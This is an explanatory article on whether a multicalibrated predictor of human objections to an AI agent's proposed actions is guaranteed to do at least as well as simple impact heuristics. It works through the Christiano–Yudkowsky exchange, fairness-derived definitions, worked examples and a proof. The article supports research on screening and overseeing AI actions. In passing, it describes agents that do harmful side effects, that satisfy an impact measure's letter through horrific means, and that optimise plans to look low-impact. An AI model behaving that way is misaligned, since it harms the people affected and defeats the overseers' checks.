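# Can a Multicalibrated Harm Predictor Be Guaranteed to Beat Every Simple Impact Heuristic?

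## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

A harm predictor is a model that estimates how likely people are to object to an action an AI system proposes. The idea comes from research on side effects, meaning damage that a system does while pursuing its goal because the goal does not rule that damage out. For example, an assistant told to free disk space may delete the only copy of someone's photographs. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists avoiding side effects as one of five practical research problems. It traces the problem to a wrong objective, meaning that the goal designers write down leaves out things they care about.

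One defence is to screen each action before it runs. A separate component scores the action, and high-scoring actions are either blocked or sent to a person for review. The score can come from an impact heuristic, a simple fixed rule based on a coarse measure of the action's effect, such as how much it deletes or whether anyone can undo it. It can also come from a harm predictor. To build one, people record whether they object to each action in a sample of proposed actions, and a learning algorithm fits a function to their verdicts.

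*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which researchers ask a system for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. They might approve of a plan to rent computers and search widely through possible remedies, but disapprove of a plan to multiply robotic laboratories that run experiments quickly and wreck the biosphere. An impact heuristic would flag the second plan because the change is huge, while a good harm predictor would flag it because people object to plans like it.

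An argument from around 2016 holds that a harm predictor makes a simple impact heuristic unnecessary, because any predictor able to identify a big change could always fall back on the heuristic and so should never do worse.

### Why researchers wanted a rule about size

The argument began as a comment on *Low impact*, an article that Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles that has since closed. The article describes an agent that avoids disastrous side effects by avoiding large side effects in general. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose enchanted brooms fill the cauldron and then flood the house. A low-impact agent would fill the cauldron while affecting everything else as little as it could.

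Limiting the size of an agent's impact is attractive because size may be simpler to define than badness. Which features of the world matter, and which changes to them count as harm, depends on the details of human values. A list of forbidden changes will have gaps, and these grow more dangerous as an agent gains the ability to affect new things. "Have fewer side effects" might have a simple core that an agent could learn with a manageable amount of training. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher on side effects, made the same case on the podcast AXRP (2021), describing the field as a minimal form of value alignment. She argued that human wishes are complicated, but a general heuristic about what people don't want might be easier to capture, and an agent that had it could at least avoid catastrophe. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a general concept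 of low impact that would restrain a powerful AI even if someone gave it a dangerous goal.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, expressed the hope as a bound. "Impact on everything people care about" is complex, but "impact on everything" is larger and perhaps much simpler, so keeping the second small keeps the first small too. In his thought experiment, aliens with quite different minds, working on the same problem, could plausibly arrive at a measure that humans would also accept as safe.

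But nobody had such a measure. Counting the things an action affects fails because every action affects everything. Even a one-gram mass on Earth accelerates the Moon towards it by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. Adding up how far each atom ends up from where it would have been if the agent had done nothing also fails, because weather is chaotic and a sneeze eventually rearranges the atmosphere. Arbital also gives cases in which an agent satisfies the letter of such a measure by doing something horrible. Told to cure cancer with minimum impact, it might kill enough people to keep the death rate unchanged. As a more modest use, Yudkowsky suggested that even if no measure could safely steer an agent, one might sort a plan's effects by size so that operators hear about every large one.

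### The exchange

The comment and Yudkowsky's reply survive under the copy of *Low impact* on the forum LessWrong. The comment is unsigned there, but it is almost certainly by Paul Christiano, who was then at UC Berkeley and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Christiano signed comments with the same view, and one with nearly the same argument, under Yudkowsky's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016). The exchange is also undated, but the neighbouring Arbital articles date from December 2015 to April 2016.

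The article contrasts low impact with a list of things not to disturb, an alternative Christiano calls a straw man. A more realistic agent would predict whether a human, if asked, would call a change problematic, and would hold back if the answer was probably yes. Nobody would have to write out the prohibitions, because the agent needs only enough information to predict human judgments. If it predicts badly, it will be unsure about many changes, and an agent that handles its uncertainty sensibly will be cautious about all of them.

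The central argument starts with an agent that cannot learn the complicated, value-laden concept of an important change, meaning one that people would object to, but can learn the simpler concept of a big change. The agent can use the simple concept to make predictions about the complicated one, since a big change might be important. If 1% of big changes are important, a reasonable learner that can grasp "big change" will predict at least as well as the rule "each big change is important with probability 1%". An agent that uses such a learner properly should behave at least as well as one that was first given an impact measure and used it to avoid or flag large consequences.

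Christiano also preferred learning because it had a better track record than working things out by hand and would fit existing systems without big changes to their architecture. And he doubted that low impact would ever have a clean theoretical definition, citing the difficulties in Yudkowsky's own article.

The signed comments on Yudkowsky's list of open problems help clarify what this argument assumes. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI making burritos should work from a deliberately narrow concept of "burrito", so that it never produces a poisonous one. Christiano replied that any agent able to learn "definitely a burrito" could use that concept to earn a high reward, so the existence of an easy concept is already a reason to expect good behaviour. But he made this argument only for the case where a process that people can actually run decides what counts as a burrito. He wrote that he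 felt "hopeless" about the other case, where the AI must extend the intended concept to new data with nothing to check it against. His optimism about harm prediction should likewise depend on there being a judge whom someone could actually consult.

In the comment on *Low impact* he also offered Yudkowsky two ways to disagree. The first is that people might specify an impact measure by hand much better than an agent could learn one, perhaps because only the hand-specified measure would carry over to radically different situations. The second, which is more damaging to the argument as he had stated it, is that the agent could learn the measure and predict objections well by using it conservatively, but training might instead produce a predictor whose strategy performs better in simple environments and generalises worse. He was thinking of the change from a weak agent with dumb plans to a smarter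 agent with cleverer plans, some of which it might have optimised to look low-impact.

That second possibility shows that being able to do something is different from doing it. For example, a student who knows a safe method for an exam question may still use a quicker one and get the question wrong.

In a point-by-point reply, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never assumed a literal list of prohibitions. He worried that the process of teaching an agent what to avoid would fail. He would worry a lot less if there were a simple, trainable concept that covered everything a powerful AI should not do, still allowed the large interventions he thought such a system should carry out, and held up in odd cases under strong optimisation.

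On uncertainty, Yudkowsky objected that people can check only so much. He imagined ten checkers, each able to do four detailed and forty quick checks a day. They would miss a catastrophic action that the AI had noticed but ranked thousandth on its list of concerns. Christiano expected there to be a few obvious things to check, but Yudkowsky feared that any procedure strict enough to catch the disasters would also flag a huge number of harmless actions, because the AI would lack the information and thinking power to tell them apart. This is a fair worry about a weak harm predictor, but it hardly favours the heuristic, because the simple measures Yudkowsky tried in *Safe impact measure* failed his own requirement that a measure not raise so many false alarms that no plan passes.

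His two reasons for studying low impact explicitly are harder to reverse. One is that he expected the first powerful systems to be limited and did not want their designers to take all learning for granted. Building low impact in deliberately might raise the odds of getting it. The other is that if low impact has a core that people can understand, they can check which generalisation a system has learned. Without that check, a system trained to flag danger may have learned some peculiar version of the concept, and it may fail the next time its range of options grows, much as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. He called safety systems that people have generalised from labelled data without understanding them "nigh-inevitable recipes for disaster".

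Taylor and colleagues retell a well-known parable about this kind of failure. An army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it does suspiciously well because the Soviet tanks were all photographed on sunny days and the network has learned to detect brightness. They also describe a case from machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich's laboratory, where a classifier learned to identify bugs on microscope slides from the size of the bubbles in the slides, which varied with the day the slides were made. Each classifier was highly accurate on the examples its makers had collected, which is the kind of accuracy Christiano's argument guarantees.

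So the two men were partly addressing different questions. Yudkowsky doubted that beating the 1% rule on the kind of action the predictor trained on was worth much, but he did not show that the predictor would lose there. Whether it would win is a mathematical question, and neither man had stated it precisely enough to prove an answer.

### Stating the claim

An action x is a proposed step together with everything the predictor is shown about it. Its label y is 1 if the chosen judge, usually a person, would object to it, and 0 otherwise. An action is objectionable if y = 1. The label records the judge's verdict, which may not match the harm the action does. Actions come from some distribution, which you can picture as all the proposals the agent makes. The harm predictor f gives each action a probability f(x).

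A heuristic h must also produce probabilities so that we can compare it with the predictor. We can turn "deletes more than a thousand files" into probabilities by calculating what fraction of past actions over the limit were objectionable, and what fraction of the rest were. The 1% in Christiano's example is one such probability.

"Predict at least as well" then needs a score. A standard choice is the Brier loss, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the label:

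E[(f(x) − y)²]

Here E means the average over the distribution of actions. Lower is better. A prediction of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the action turns out objectionable and 0.81 if it doesn't. Suppose a predictor gives the same probability v to a whole set of actions, of which a fraction p are objectionable. Its loss on that set is

p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = p(1 − p) + (v − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the loss that remains because the predictor cannot tell those actions apart. The other term is zero when v equals p, so the predictor minimizes its average Brier loss by giving the true rate.

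A predictor with v = p on every such set is calibrated, meaning that of the actions to which it assigns probability v, a fraction v turn out to be objectionable. Calibration alone is a weak property. If 3% of all actions are objectionable, a predictor that assigns 3% to every action is perfectly calibrated but useless for screening.

The last ingredient is the subclass, written g, which is a set of actions on which somebody wants accuracy separately: database operations, say, or payments, or everything that cannot be undone. Subclasses may overlap. The claim in full is that for every subclass g in a given list, and every heuristic h in a given list,

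E[(f(x) − y)² | g] ≤ E[(h(x) − y)² | g] + ε

where the bar means that the average runs only over actions in g. The slack ε is the amount by which the predictor may fall short of the heuristic.

How small ε must be depends on how rare objections are. If 1% of Christiano's big changes are objectionable, the rule that gives each of them probability 1% has a loss of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. A predictor that gives each of them probability zero has a loss of 0.01, which is only 0.0001 higher. Even a theorem with a slack of 0.001 would therefore allow a predictor that completely misses the risk the heuristic was meant to catch.

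### Why the claim is not true by definition

If the only subclass were "all actions", the claim would be easy to prove. A learner that picks the rule with the lowest average loss from a set that includes the heuristic cannot have a higher average loss than the heuristic, apart from errors due to a limited sample. This part of Christiano's argument plainly works, but problems arise with smaller sets of actions.

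Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions. Of these, 900 are file edits, all small changes. People object to 190 of the 200 edits that touch confidential files and to none of the other 700. The remaining 100 actions are database operations, none of which involve confidential files. Fifty are big changes, and people object to 40 of them. The other 50 are small and harmless.

This example uses a crude learner that classifies each action by a single yes-or-no question and assigns a probability to each answer. The available questions include "is this a big change?" and "does this touch a confidential file?" Because the first is available, the learner grasps the concept of a big change in Christiano's sense.

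With the question about size, the learner would reproduce the impact heuristic, assigning a harm probability of 0.8 to big changes (40 out of 50) and 0.2 to small ones (190 out of 950). With the question about confidentiality, it assigns 0.95 to actions that touch confidential files (190 out of 200) and 0.05 to the rest (40 out of 800). The confidentiality predictions have a much lower average loss, so the learner selects that question and becomes the harm predictor.

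| Actions | Number | Loss of the harm predictor | Loss of the impact heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 1,000 | 0.0475 | 0.16 |
| File edits | 900 | 0.0125 | 0.167 |
| Database operations | 100 | 0.3625 | 0.10 |

The predictor's overall loss is less than a third of the heuristic's, but on database operations its loss is more than three times the heuristic's. Anyone who used this agent mainly for database work would therefore have been safer with the heuristic. The predictor gives each of the 100 database operations a 5% chance of being objectionable, when 40% of them are. It is still perfectly calibrated because it also gives 5% to 700 harmless file edits, and 40 objectionable actions out of 800 is 5%.

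This is a small example of Christiano's second worry. The learner could have used the better strategy for databases, but it chose one that performed better elsewhere. This happened without a change of situation or an adversary, and the database operations were in the training data from the start.

A learner that could use both questions would do better. It would predict 0.95 for confidential edits, 0.8 for big database operations and zero for everything else, and its loss on databases would fall to 0.08, below the heuristic's 0.10. But someone would first have to notice that a question was missing, which is hard when a real agent's actions differ in thousands of ways.

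At the other extreme, a predictor could give the true probability of an objection for every action. By the formula above, applied one action at a time, no heuristic using the same information can beat that predictor on any subclass, even with ε at zero. But no one can train it from a finite number of verdicts. A useful theorem would need a much weaker condition on f that still rules out what happened to the databases.

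## What do multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability ask of a predictor?

In the database example, the harm predictor was calibrated overall only because its mistakes on database operations and file edits cancelled out. The obvious fix is to check it separately on database operations and on every other subclass that somebody cares about. Multiaccuracy, multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are precise versions of that check, and none of them requires knowing the true probability of an objection to a particular action.

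### The origin in fairness research

Multicalibration comes from work on discrimination by algorithms. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, considered a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a mortgage. In one community, people are poor on average and unlikely to repay. An algorithm built to maximise the bank's returns may focus on learning about everyone else, where there is more to gain, and give each member of this community the same low probability of repaying. If that probability equals the community's repayment rate, the predictor is perfectly calibrated on the community, but the bank still turns away the members who would have repaid.

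To protect those members, the predictor would have to be calibrated on them as a separate group. But it can't be calibrated on every possible group, because a single person is a group, and so this would require perfect prediction, which no algorithm can learn from a limited sample. The compromise is to fix a list of groups in advance. The list can be very long and its groups can overlap, but a simple computation on the available data, such as checking a combination of four attributes, must determine who belongs to each.

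Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with the example of an auditor who waits for the outcomes and then produces a group that did better than predicted. The algorithm may have missed the group's potential, or the members may just have been lucky. Anyone can pick out a group of lucky people afterwards, so it is fair to judge the algorithm only on groups that somebody could have identified beforehand. The same applies to an agent's actions, because after an accident one can always describe a subclass of actions that contains the accident and little else.

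### Multiaccuracy

Suppose a coding agent proposes 1,000 actions. Some are irreversible, such as deleting a file that has no backup. Some reach outside the agent's project, for example into the user's personal folders.

| Actions | Number | Objectionable | Objection rate | Scores of a misleading predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, inside the project | 600 | 30 | 5% | 0% |
| Reversible, outside | 200 | 10 | 5% | 20% |
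| Irreversible, inside | 100 | 10 | 10% | 40% |
| Irreversible, outside | 100 | 50 | 50% | 20% |

Let the list contain three subclasses: all actions, irreversible actions, and actions outside the project. Write g(x) = 1 if action x belongs to subclass g, and g(x) = 0 if it doesn't. A predictor f is multiaccurate if, for every g in the list,

|E[g(x)(y − f(x))]| ≤ α

The difference y − f(x) is the predictor's error on one action, and multiplying it by g(x) sets the error to zero for actions outside the subclass. The test error α is the largest allowed average of this product.

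A predictor that gives every action a 10% chance of being objectionable passes the test for "all actions", because 100 of the 1,000 are objectionable. But 60 of the 200 irreversible actions, or 30%, are objectionable, so its scores there are 20 percentage points too low. Irreversible actions are a fifth of the total, so the error weighted by group size is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

The average runs over all actions, so errors on a small subclass look small. Dividing by the subclass's share of actions gives the error inside it. With a test error of 0.01, scores on irreversible actions can be off by 5 points on average, and scores on a subclass that makes up 1% of actions can be off by any amount. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoided this by measuring errors inside each subclass, but they had to assume that every listed subclass has some minimum size. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta,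 Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) averages over everything, as here. It also lets g be any weighting between −1 and 1, so g need not mark out a set.

This condition was originally called "multi-AE", for accuracy in expectation, and *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026) traces how it fits into the later theory. It is a weak condition because errors can cancel inside a subclass. In the last column of the table, the misleading predictor predicts 40 objections to irreversible actions inside the project and 20 to those outside, and the total of 60 is exactly right. Its totals are also right for actions outside the project and for all actions, so it is multiaccurate with α = 0. Yet it rates irreversible actions as twice as risky inside the project as outside, when they are really a fifth as risky. Its Brier loss is 0.096, while predicting 10% for every action gives 0.09, so a perfectly multiaccurate predictor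 can do worse than one that ignores its input.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration prevents this kind of cancellation by checking each score separately within each subclass. For every g in the list, it requires

Σᵥ |E[g(x) · 1{f(x) = v} · (y − v)]| ≤ α

The sum runs over the predictor's scores v, and 1{f(x) = v} equals 1 for actions with score v and 0 for the rest. Because the absolute value is inside the sum, an overestimate at one score can no longer cancel an underestimate at another.

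Among irreversible actions, the misleading predictor gives 20% to a hundred actions with an objection rate of 50%, and 40% to another hundred with a rate of 10%. The first prediction is 30 points too low and the second is 30 points too high. Each group is a tenth of all actions, so each contributes an error of 0.03. The two errors cancel under multiaccuracy, which counts their signs, but add up to 0.06 under multicalibration, which counts only their sizes.

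Multicalibration implies multiaccuracy, since the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (Dwork, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses an example with two individuals to show that the converse is false. Each individual has a 1/2 probability of a positive outcome, and the predictor gives one of them a score of 0 and the other a score of 1. The average score is correct, but each score is off by 1/2.

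In practice, someone has to group nearby scores, because if every action gets a slightly different score, each score has only one verdict and no rate to compare it with. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues divide the scores into narrow bands and skip any band that holds too small a part of a subclass, so their version leaves a small fraction of each subclass unchecked.

Calibrated multiaccuracy lies between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. It requires multiaccuracy on the listed subclasses and calibration over all actions together. It is easier to achieve than multicalibration and is enough for some purposes. The misleading predictor would fail this condition too, because its scores of 0% and 40% are wrong even when the subclasses are ignored.

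### The patching algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave a way to build a multicalibrated predictor. It is simple enough to run by hand:

1. Start with some predictor. They give every individual a probability of 1/2, but any other starting point works.
2. Look for a subclass g and a score v such that the actions in g with score v have an objection rate clearly different from v.
3. Change the score of those actions to the observed rate.
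4. Repeat until the search finds nothing.

The predictor starts with a score of 10% for all 1,000 actions, which gives a Brier loss of 0.09. The search finds the 200 irreversible actions, which have an objection rate of 30%. The first patch raises their scores to 30%, and the loss falls to 0.082.

The algorithm next checks actions outside the project that have a score of 30%. These are the 100 actions that are both irreversible and outside the project, and people object to half of them. The second patch raises their score to 50%, and the loss falls to 0.078. The algorithm could single out this group, even though "irreversible and outside" was never on the list, because the first patch had given irreversible actions a score of their own.

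Two mistakes remain. The 800 reversible actions still have a score of 10%, but their rate is 5%. The irreversible actions inside the project still have the 30% score from the first patch, but their rate is 10%. Correcting them in that order lowers the loss to 0.076 and then to 0.072. The predictor now gives the true rate in every row of the table, and the search finds no more mistakes.

Since a patch can leave other scores wrong, as the second one did here, it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. The Brier loss shows that it must. When a set of actions has objection rate p and score v, moving the score to p removes the (v − p)² part of its loss and leaves the rest alone. If the set is a share m of all actions, the overall loss falls by

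m(v − p)²

For the first patch this is 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008, and for the second it is 0.1 × 0.2² = 0.004.

Suppose the algorithm makes a patch only when m|v − p|, the error measured over all actions, is above a threshold t. Because m is at most 1, each patch lowers the loss by more than t². The loss started at 0.09 and cannot go below zero, so the algorithm can make at most 0.09/t² patches. With t = 0.01, the limit is 900 patches, although the example needed only four.

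The same argument shows that patching makes the predictor more accurate in a deeper sense. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, set out the standard split of the loss. If p*(x) is the true probability that the judge objects to action x, then

E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(f(x) − p*(x))²] + E[(y − p*(x))²]

The last term depends only on how unpredictable the verdicts are, so no patch can change it. When a patch lowers the loss, it therefore lowers the average squared distance between the predictor's scores and the true probabilities p* by the same amount, even though nobody observes p*.

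This argument holds however complicated the verdicts are, because the finished predictor is the starting predictor plus a series of patches, and each patch only has to recognise a listed subclass and a score. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that if a circuit of size s can recognise any listed subclass, and each subclass contains at least a share γ of the actions, then a multicalibrated predictor exists with a size of at most a constant times s/(α⁴γ), where α is the error allowed inside a subclass. This theorem suits Christiano's agent, which can learn only simple concepts, because the bound does not depend on how complicated human values are.

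Searching for a subclass on which the predictor is miscalibrated takes the most computation. Checking every subclass in turn takes time proportional to the length of the list, but a learning algorithm can sometimes find a bad subclass faster by looking for a pattern in the predictor's errors. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that building a multicalibrated predictor is about as hard as weak agnostic learning, where the task is to find a rule somewhat better than guessing whenever the list contains a good one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no method is fast for every long list.

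Each patch changes which sets the algorithm examines next, so if it keeps reusing the same sample of verdicts, it may begin to correct scores for coincidences in that sample. The published algorithm limits this by submitting its current score for a set and receiving the observed rate only if the two clearly differ. This affects how many labelled actions it needs.

### Outcome indistinguishability

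*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) addresses a different question, which is what makes a predicted probability good when the event can happen only once. A predictor might give a patient a 30% chance of surviving five years, but the patient either survives or doesn't, and nobody can repeat the five years to see how often the patient would survive.

Their answer is to use the predictor to make up outcomes. For each action x, draw a simulated label ỹ that equals 1 with probability f(x). If the predictor is good, the simulated labels should look like real ones. A test A is any procedure that receives an action and a label and outputs 0 or 1. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for a list of tests if, for every A in the list,

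|Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ α

The illustration they use is a medical board auditing a program that estimates survival. The board receives patient files in which the outcomes are either what happened or what the program's probabilities generated, and it should be unable to tell which. For the coding agent, picture a reviewer reading a log in which each action carries the mark "objected" or "fine". How hard the predictor is to catch depends on what else the reviewer can see, and Dwork and colleagues define four levels:

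| Level | What the tester can use | Matching condition |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The action and its label | Multiaccuracy |
| Sample access | Also the predictor's score for that action | Multicalibration |
| Oracle access | Also its scores for any other actions the tester asks about | Stronger than multicalibration |
| Code access | The program that computes the scores | Stronger still |

The match between no-access outcome indistinguishability and multiaccuracy follows from a line of algebra. Suppose a test outputs 1 when the action is in subclass g and its label is 1. It outputs 1 with probability E[g(x)y] on real labels and E[g(x)f(x)] on simulated labels. The absolute difference, |E[g(x)(y − f(x))]|, is the multiaccuracy error for g.

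It also works in the other direction. Whatever a test does with an action and a label, the gap it detects is

|E[(A(x, 1) − A(x, 0))(y − f(x))]|

The first bracket is 1 for actions where only the label 1 triggers the test, −1 where only the label 0 does, and 0 where the label makes no difference. Every such test therefore weights the predictor's errors, and a predictor that is multiaccurate on the sets that define those weights passes the test. If the test also takes the score as input, the weights can depend on the score too, and multicalibration checks errors by subclass and score together. Dwork and colleagues fully prove that the first kind of test corresponds to multiaccuracy and the second to multicalibration, with some loss in α from rounding the scores and from small subclasses.

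The misleading predictor shows why it matters whether a reviewer can see the scores. A reviewer who counts objections to irreversible actions finds 60 per thousand actions in the real log and, on average, 60 in the simulated one. But a reviewer who can see the scores and counts only objections to irreversible actions scored at 20% finds 50 in the real log and about 20 in the simulated one. Gopalan and Hu explain that ordinary calibration is the case where the tester sees the score and the label but nothing about the action.

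Oracle access lets a reviewer looking at a deletion ask what score the predictor would give the same deletion in another folder. This is an advantage only if the reviewer can choose questions after seeing the action. Dwork and colleagues show that if the tester must ask every question before seeing the action and keep only a short summary of the answers, suitable sample-access tests do just as well.

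Patching works at all four levels. When a test detects a gap, the algorithm shifts the scores in the direction that narrows it, and the same squared-error argument shows that the process ends after at most a constant times 1/α² rounds. At the lower two levels, the predictor's size grows in proportion to the size of the tests and to 1/α². With oracle access, size can grow much faster because each patch includes a test that calls the previous version of the predictor. If a test makes ten calls, each round can multiply the number of copies of the initial predictor by ten, so twenty rounds could require 10²⁰ copies. The bound on size is exponential in 1/α² for oracle access and doubly exponential for code access.

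Dwork and colleagues prove that some blow-up of this kind is unavoidable at the oracle level, provided that counting the fully connected groups in a network is as hard as computer scientists believe. They treat this as a reason to let auditors query risk-scoring programs directly, such as those used by courts, because auditors can then run much stronger tests than they could with past predictions alone. Comparing a predictor with an impact heuristic requires only sample access, since the comparison uses the action, the label, the predictor's score and the heuristic's score.

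### What the conditions say about a single action

A multicalibrated predictor can still be wrong about every individual action. Suppose the agent wants to delete an old log file outside the project. The objection rate is 30% among irreversible actions, 20% among actions outside the project, and 50% among actions that are both. Deletions of old log files presumably have yet another rate. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such rates the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that people who say a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone assume a solution to this problem without defending it. Someone who had a solution could work out each individual's probability directly and would not need the assurance that calibration offers.

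*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) takes the more practical view that we cannot learn one individual's probability from data, but we can learn the average over a large enough class. A predictor that gets such an average wrong must be wrong about someone in the class. On this view, a multicalibrated predictor is one that a long list of tests has failed to refute. That seems the right reading, though a predictor can pass all of those tests and still be badly mistaken. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can produce an incorrect model whose faults no efficient test will find.

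Such a model can be far off on individual actions. Suppose an agent is updating an application, and its proposed actions are equally likely to change the format of the database, the code that reads the database, both, or neither. People object exactly when an action changes only one, because that breaks the application. Let the list contain "changes the database" and "changes the code". People object to half the actions in each group, so a predictor that gives every action a 50% chance of objection is perfectly multicalibrated, even though the true probability is always 0 or 1.

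Adding the subclass "changes both" to the list would expose the problem, but longer lists have the same weakness. Casacuberta and colleagues describe the general case, in which an action has k yes-or-no features and the label depends on whether an odd number of them are "yes". A constant prediction of 50% remains perfectly multicalibrated even if the list includes every combination of fewer than k features. In the database case, a reviewer with the simple rule "object if exactly one of the two changes" would get every verdict right and beat the multicalibrated predictor, because nothing on the predictor's list corresponds to that rule.

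## Why does a multicalibrated predictor match every listed heuristic on every listed subclass?

Adding the reviewer's rule about database and code changes to the predictor's list would stop the rule from beating the predictor. If a predictor passes two tests for a heuristic h and a subclass g, it can be at most slightly worse than h on g. The proof needs only school algebra.

### The proof

Write f and h for the scores that the predictor and the heuristic give to one action. Their squared errors differ by

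(f − y)² − (h − y)² = (f − h)(f + h − 2y)

The last bracket equals 2(f − y) − (f − h), so

(f − y)² − (h − y)² = 2(f − h)(f − y) − (f − h)²

A positive result means the heuristic did better on this action. Suppose people object to an action (y = 1) that the predictor scored at 0.2 and the heuristic at 0.5. The left side is 0.64 − 0.25 = 0.39, and the right side is 0.48 − 0.09 = 0.39.

Now multiply both sides by g, which is 1 inside the subclass and 0 outside it, and average over all actions:

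E[g(f − y)²] − E[g(h − y)²] = 2E[gf(f − y)] − 2E[gh(f − y)] − E[g(f − h)²]

This equation is still exact. The first two terms on the right are averages of the predictor's error, f − y, one weighted by the subclass times the predictor's own score and the other by the subclass times the heuristic's score. If the error on each test is at most α, each of these terms contributes at most 2α, so the right side is at most 4α − E[g(f − h)²].

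The left side counts zero for every action outside g. Dividing by P(g), the share of actions that belong to g, gives the difference between the two losses inside the subclass:

excess loss within g ≤ (4α − E[g(f − h)²]) / P(g)

So the claim holds with slack ε = 4α/P(g). If the test error α is 0.001, the slack is 0.04 on a subclass that makes up 10% of all actions and 0.4 on one that makes up 1%. A slack of 0.4 makes the guarantee almost useless, because always predicting 0.5 already keeps the loss at 0.25.

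Dividing the subtracted term by P(g) gives the average squared gap between the two sets of scores within g. A predictor that passes both tests with zero error beats the heuristic by exactly this gap. If their scores differ by 0.2 on every action in g, the predictor's loss is lower by 0.04. A predictor that passes can therefore disagree strongly with the heuristic only where disagreeing lowers its loss.

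Outcome indistinguishability explains why the bound has this form. If the labels were drawn from the predictor's own probabilities, f would be the true probability for every action, the error on both tests would be zero, and the heuristic's loss would exceed f's by the average squared gap between them. Using real labels instead changes the result of each test by at most α, and each test's error is doubled in the loss comparison, which gives the 4α in the bound.

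### What has to be on the list

Multicalibration on g bounds the test weighted by gf, because it limits the total of the errors at each score v, and multiplying each error by v, which is at most 1, cannot increase that total. But multicalibration on g does not bound the test weighted by gh unless the heuristic h is also on the list.

For a yes-or-no heuristic, it is enough to list g and the big changes in g. Suppose h gives probability a to big changes and a lower probability b to small ones. Then gh equals b times g plus (a − b) times "big changes in g". If the errors on these two sets are at most α, the error under gh is at most bα + (a − b)α = aα. The list doesn't depend on a and b, so the predictor also matches the version of the heuristic with the best possible probabilities for that subclass.

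The predictor also matches weighted averages of the listed heuristics. If the error weighted by gh is at most α when h is a rule about size and when h is a rule about reversibility, it is at most α when h is any weighted average of the two. Combinations such as "big and irreversible" are not averages, so they must be listed separately.

The harm predictor that did badly on database operations gave all of them a score of 5%, while the impact heuristic gave 80% to big changes and 20% to small ones. Database operations were a tenth of all actions. The predictor's error is only 0.00175 on the test weighted by its own score, but 0.0295 on the test weighted by the heuristic's score. With these values, the exact formula gives an excess loss of 0.2625, which is the difference between 0.3625 and 0.10 in the earlier table. An auditor with α set at 0.01 would have rejected this predictor. In general,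 if a predictor's loss on g exceeds that of h by ε, the error on at least one of the two tests is εP(g)/4 or more, and patching can use the failed test to correct the scores.

The multicalibration tests address the worry that Christiano's learner might understand "big change" but not use the concept where it mattered. They check the finished predictor, regardless of what the learner was able to do. The predictor fails them if it ignores the concept on a listed subclass where using it would have helped a lot.

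Errors are still hard to detect when objections are rare. Suppose big changes are a tenth of all actions, 1% of them are objectionable, and the predictor gives every big change a score of zero. The test finds an error of only 0.00001 when weighted by the heuristic's score of 0.01, compared with 0.001 when weighted by membership in the set of big changes. This hundredfold difference is a good reason to list the set as well as the heuristic's scores.

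### A predictor that is calibrated overall and still loses

Calibrated multiaccuracy, which drops the test weighted by gf and requires calibration only over all actions together, isn't enough for this guarantee.

Suppose a predictor scores a coding agent's commands by their length. The objection rates here are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Actions | Number | Predictor's score | Objection rate |
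|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible, long command | 250 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Irreversible, short command | 250 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Reversible, long command | 250 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Reversible, short command | 250 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Overall, people object to 60% of the actions scored 0.6 and to 40% of those scored 0.4, so the predictor is calibrated. Its average score and the objection rate are both 0.5 in each subclass. But among irreversible actions it ranks the commands backwards. Its loss there is 0.24 + 0.2² = 0.28, while a heuristic that always predicts 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

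The error in the test weighted by gh is zero because h is constant and the average score is right. The error in the test weighted by gf equals 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.01. The average of g(f − h)² is 0.005, so the excess loss is (2 × 0.01 − 0.005)/0.5 = 0.03, as expected.

Over all actions the predictor still has the lower loss, 0.24 against 0.25. The proof explains this too, because when g is the set of all actions, overall calibration is enough to make the test weighted by f equal zero. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for yes-or-no verdicts, showing that a calibrated, multiaccurate predictor, cut at 0.5, does at least as well over the whole population as the best rule on its list. Without calibration, even this guarantee fails. The paper constructs a case where a listed rule has a correlation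 of 1/2 with the labels, which for a yes-or-no rule means being right three times in four, while no adjustment of a multiaccurate predictor's scores does better than guessing. Overall calibration therefore gives a guarantee for the average over all actions, but not for each subclass.

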